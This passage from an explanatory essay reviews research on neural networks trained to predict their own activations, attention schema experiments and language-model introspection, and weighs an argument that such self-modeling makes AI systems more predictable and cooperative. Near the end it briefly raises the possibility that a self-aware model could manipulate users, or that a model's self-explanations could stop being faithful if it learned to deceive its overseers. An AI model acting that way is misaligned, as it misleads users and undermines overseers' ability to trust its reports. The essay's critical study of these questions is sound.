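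Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, observed a milder version of this. They studied agents meant to handle new reward functions without further training. Such agents do well only on rewards that a weighted sum of their features can express, and if two states have identical features, no weighted sum can reward one more than the other. Training only on next-state prediction tended to make the features of different states more similar, which narrowed the range of tasks the agent could handle. Adding a simple regularizer that kept the features diverse let the method match or surpass more complex methods.

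Their agents predict future states, while the networks of Premakumar and colleagues predict current activations, so the finding doesn't transfer directly. In the self-modeling study, the classification loss also guards against complete collapse, but it preserves only the differences that matter for classification. An MNIST network could lose everything that distinguishes one 3 from another without losing accuracy. The two complexity measures might well improve as a result, but the network would be less useful for any task that depends on those differences.

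A common safeguard is the stop-gradient, which treats the target as a constant when computing gradients. *VCLMU* (2026), a model of how cells respond to interventions, uses one to keep the target "from moving merely to match the prediction", but the self-modeling hypothesis depends on that movement.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A stop-gradient on the targets would make a good control for the self-modeling study, but the activations would still affect the loss through the predictions, which the final layer computes from those same activations. At W = 0.5I in the earlier example, the total pull toward zero is (0.5, 0.25). The targets contribute a pull of (1, 0.5), and the predictions contribute a push of (0.5, 0.25) in the opposite direction, because larger activations would raise predictions that are too low. Holding the targets constant would leave only the push,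 and the activations would grow. If complexity still fell, the network could not be getting simpler by making its activations easier to predict.

| Control run | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Activation regularization, on size and separately on variance | Does a penalty without prediction lower both complexity measures as much? |
| Weight decay | Does self-modeling achieve anything that the standard method does not? |
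| Self-modeling with a stop-gradient on the targets | Does the effect require the network to change what it predicts? |
| Predicting the activations of a second, already trained network | Would any demanding extra task have the same effect? |
| Predicting only layers that the final layer cannot read | Is the effect stronger when copying is impossible? |

Each control would need to be run at several strengths, because a strong enough penalty of almost any kind will make a network look simple. The networks should then be compared at equal test accuracy. If activation regularization gave the same weight spread and RLCT as self-modeling, there would be little reason to attribute the simplification to self-prediction. If self-modeling lowered them further, the next step would be to check the self-prediction error.

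## Whether a simpler network is easier to predict and more cooperative

AE Studio's interest in self-modeling rests on an argument about alignment that goes well beyond the complexity measurements. Premakumar and colleagues make it in the 2024 paper and again in the later post. It has three premises:

1. Learning to predict its own activations makes a network simpler.
2. A simpler network is easier for others to predict, including other AI agents and human overseers.
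3. Agents that can predict one another cooperate better.

If all of this is true, adding a self-modeling task to training could make AI systems more cooperative and easier to oversee. The 2024 experiments tested only whether self-modeling makes networks simpler.

The method might also have a low alignment tax, meaning that developers would give up little performance or money to make a system behave as intended. A "negative alignment tax" is a gain in capability that comes with the gain in alignment. The research program that Berg described is a search for methods with a negative alignment tax, and *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* suggests that self-modeling may be one.

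Except in the small networks that collapsed, the evidence so far suggests that self-modeling has little effect on accuracy, since only the movie-review networks became more accurate. The method would still be attractive if it improved alignment without reducing accuracy.

### Simple does not mean predictable

A self-modeling network has access to its own activations, while another agent would normally see only the input image or the network's earlier answers. A low self-prediction error is therefore poor evidence that another agent could predict the network.

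A low RLCT also doesn't guarantee predictability. In the contrived model described earlier, a random lookup table had a lower RLCT than the identity function. Someone who has seen a few examples of the identity function can guess the rest, but has to memorize a random table entry by entry.

Predicting a network's activations more accurately also doesn't always mean predicting its behavior more accurately. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever a certain activation is above 0.5. An observer who predicts 0.49 when the activation is 0.51 has a squared error of only 0.0004 but gets the answer wrong. If the activation is always either 2 or 10, an observer who always guesses 6 has a squared error of 16 but gets every answer right.

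Digit classifiers are a poor place to test whether self-modeling makes a network easier to predict. The baseline networks were close to 100 percent accurate on MNIST, so anyone who can read digits can already predict nearly all their answers. Self-modeling could make a noticeable difference only to how well people predict the networks' mistakes and their answers on unusual images.

### Can one network judge another's attention?

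Two studies of attention come closer to testing the social part of the argument. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention is a set of scores that determine how much each part of the input influences later processing. An attention schema in such a network is an added component that learns to predict the network's own attention.

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, compared five ways of connecting attention to a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. In the arrangement closest to Graziano's theory, the recurrent network predicted the result of attention and also switched individual attention scores on or off. The agents played two cooperative games, one in which they had to avoid randomly moving ghosts and one in which two agents cleaned a maze together.

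The attention schema arrangement did best in both games, but Liu and colleagues called the results preliminary and the advantages "marginal". Premakumar and colleagues overstate these results by citing them as evidence that an attention schema "greatly improves performance" when agents must cooperate. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that predicted its attention but could not switch scores off, and it was not one of the two best variants. The benefit may therefore not have come from prediction alone, which is all the self-modeling task involves.

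In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Kathryn Farrell, Kirsten Ziman and Graziano adapted this architecture to images and tested whether one network could judge another's attention. They first trained networks with an attention schema ("schema networks") and without one ("control networks") to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. The schema networks' training objective was 95 percent classification and 5 percent predicting their own attention.

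Each network then served as a sender or a receiver. The researchers recorded the sender's attention scores for 730 images and made a scrambled copy of each record. The receiver had to tell real records from scrambled ones. The sender and receiver had learned different pairs of categories. The researchers froze all of the receiver's layers except the last block, trained it on 1,314 labeled records, and tested it on another 146. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

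| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Each figure is an average of 27 measurements. The sender's schema made a much larger difference than the receiver's, adding 18 percentage points for control receivers and 26 for schema receivers. The receiver's schema added 10 points when the sender also had one, but when the sender had none it added only 1.8, which is within the margin of error. This is some evidence that a network judges another's attention better after learning to model its own, but only if the other network also has a schema.

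Farrell and colleagues take the sender effect as a sign that a self-model restructures a network and makes it easier for others to interpret. But they did not measure RLCT or weight spread, so they could not show that the schema networks were simpler or that simplicity caused the higher scores.

### The on/off mask

Another possible explanation is that the researchers recorded attention scores differently for the two types of network. In a schema network, the added component produces a mask of ones and zeros, which multiplies the attention scores and sets some of them to zero. According to the methods section, the researchers saved the scores after this step for schema networks, but saved the ordinary, unmasked scores for control networks.

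The receivers were therefore judging two different kinds of record. If the mask tends to switch off whole rows or blocks of scores, a real record would have solid regions of zeros, while a scrambled copy would have them scattered throughout. A receiver could learn to spot this difference without learning anything else about the sender's attention. It is unknown whether the masks had such regular patterns, but the mask could account for much of the sender effect.

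To find out, researchers would need to train one group of networks with the mask but no prediction task, and another with the prediction task but no mask. If the first group's attention were as easy to judge as that of the schema networks, self-prediction would not be the cause.

A second experiment tested whether the schema networks did better only because their extra components made them better at learning any new task. The researchers retrained networks on a second pair of image categories and found no significant difference between schema and control networks. They acknowledge that the test had little statistical power, so the null result is weak evidence. The test also concerned the receiver's ability to learn, so it does not rule out an effect of the mask on the sender's records.

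The judging task is also limited as a test of simplicity. The simplest possible attention would give every part of the image the same score, so scrambling the record would change nothing and a receiver could do no better than chance. High accuracy shows that the sender's attention has a recognizable structure, but not that it is simple.

### Coloring an image together

Farrell and colleagues also tested cooperation directly. Two networks colored the same image over many turns. Each could see which pixels it and its partner had already painted, but not which ones its partner was about to choose. Both received the same reward:

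R = 0.5 × (new pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × (overlapping pixels))

where overlapping pixels are those that both networks chose on the same turn. Ten new pixels with no overlap earn 5 points, but a single overlapping pixel cuts that to 1.85. A network that can anticipate its partner's choices can paint more without a collision.

Teams of two schema networks earned a mean reward of 2.04, about 16 percent more than the 1.76 earned by teams of two control networks. Mixed teams earned 1.91. Average overlap was 54.5 pixels per image for schema teams, 54.9 for mixed teams and 57.8 for control teams.

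In the mixed teams, the schema network learned to paint few pixels, while its control partner painted more and more. This behavior is ambiguous, but the researchers infer that the control network had learned to predict the schema network, which was less able to predict its partner and therefore held back.

But an unequal division of labor reduces overlap even if neither painter can predict the other. If two painters each choose 50 pixels at random from 1,000, their choices overlap on 2.5 pixels on average. If one chooses 10 and the other 90, the total is still 100, but the average overlap falls to 0.9.

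The schema teams provide better evidence. After about the fifteenth of 50 rounds of training, both networks began to choose more pixels while their overlap fell. This looks like coordination, but it could depend on patterns the two networks developed while training together, such as keeping to different parts of the image. Pairing each network with one it had not trained with would show whether it had become more predictable in general.

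### Self-knowledge in language models

Researchers have also asked whether a language model that learns to describe its own behavior has gained self-knowledge, or whether its behavior has just become easier to predict.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models (trained them further) to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, they gave a model the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of its continuation, without letting it write out the continuation or any reasoning. They then trained a second model on the same kind of data to predict the first model's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted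 GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time.

The outside model learned from examples of the first model's behavior after training, so it should also have benefited if the training had only made that behavior more regular. Binder and colleagues also tested the models on prompts where their answers were about as varied after training as before, and the models kept their advantage in predicting themselves. They concluded that the models had some access to facts about themselves that an outside model lacked.

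Models could not, however, predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge from the user would change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, had more success with hints. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, multiple-choice questions that included a suggested answer, and trained it to say how its answer would change without the suggestion. The training explanations described the model's original behavior. That behavior drifted during training, although a penalty kept the drift small. When the old and new behavior required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time.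 The figure was 82 percent for moral judgments about Reddit stories and 63 percent for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the behavior drifted further and the explanations fit the old behavior better than the new.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the new behavior was simply easier to explain. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on explanations of the new behavior, explained it correctly 78.5 percent of the time. The first model had scored the same on the original behavior, so the new behavior was no easier to explain. The first model explained its own new behavior better than the fresh copy did. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand when the effect appears, and that they trained and tested each model on only one narrow task.

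These results are evidence of self-knowledge, but they give little support to the claim that self-modeling makes a system transparent to others. In Binder's experiments, the evidence for self-knowledge was that the outsider predicted the model's behavior less accurately than the model itself did. An overseer could benefit by asking the model about itself, but would then depend on its honesty. Guo and colleagues say it is unknown whether a model's explanations would stay faithful if it learned to deceive.

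Neither study directly tests the self-modeling hypothesis. Binder and colleagues recorded the correct answers before training, as did Guo and colleagues in their main experiments, so a model could not reduce its loss by making its behavior easier to predict. In Premakumar and colleagues' study, the networks could reduce their loss by changing their activations to make them easier to predict.

### When being predictable does not help

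Premakumar and colleagues illustrate the value of predictability with lions that hunt as a group. One starts the chase, several steer the prey and another waits in ambush, so each has to anticipate the others. Predictability helps the lions because they all want the same thing. Agents also had a common goal in the coloring task and in Liu and colleagues' games, in which they shared their rewards and had nothing to gain by exploiting one another.

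Predictability can be harmful when interests conflict. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, but a player whose opponent correctly predicts 70 percent of their choices loses an average of 40 cents a round. Farrell and colleagues agree that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition.

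Many real situations mix shared and conflicting interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who always defects is as predictable as one who always cooperates, but only the second is cooperative, and that player is easy to exploit. Predictability lets others adjust to an agent, but whether they will like its behavior depends on its goals.

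Human overseers would want to be able to predict an AI system even if its goals conflicted with theirs, and perhaps especially then. But a user who wants a harmful answer also benefits from knowing exactly which requests the system will refuse. A system that reliably does something harmful is no better aligned than an erratic one, though it is easier to catch.

### Cautions and follow-up work

*Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* says it is unclear whether the method would work in larger models, harder tasks or systems of several agents. If the spare-capacity explanation is right, a model already working near its limits might lose some performance, so the alignment tax would be highest for the most demanding uses.

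The researchers also worry that self-modeling could increase capabilities in dangerous ways, for instance if greater self-awareness made a system better at manipulating its users. This worry is in tension with the hope for a negative alignment tax, since the same gain in capability could make the method more appealing or more dangerous. Possible consciousness presents a similar conflict, and they say developers would need a more rigorous way to weigh its social benefits against the moral claims it might create.

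One reader of the post asked whether the team would directly test the promised gain in interpretability, using existing methods for examining a network's internals. The reader also asked whether the network predicts its activations by passing them almost straight to the output or by recomputing them separately, and whether fine-tuning a language model on self-prediction would have similar effects. The team does not appear to have published experiments that answer these questions.

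AE Studio told the reader that it was "actively pursuing" work on cooperation inspired by attention schema theory. It still lists self-modeling among its research interests, alongside self-other overlap, a separate method that trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. AE Studio does not appear to have published a test of whether networks trained to predict their own activations cooperate better. The closest published result is the study by Farrell and colleagues, which AE Studio helped to fund. Its code and data are public, so other researchers could check the effect of the mask without rebuilding the experiment.
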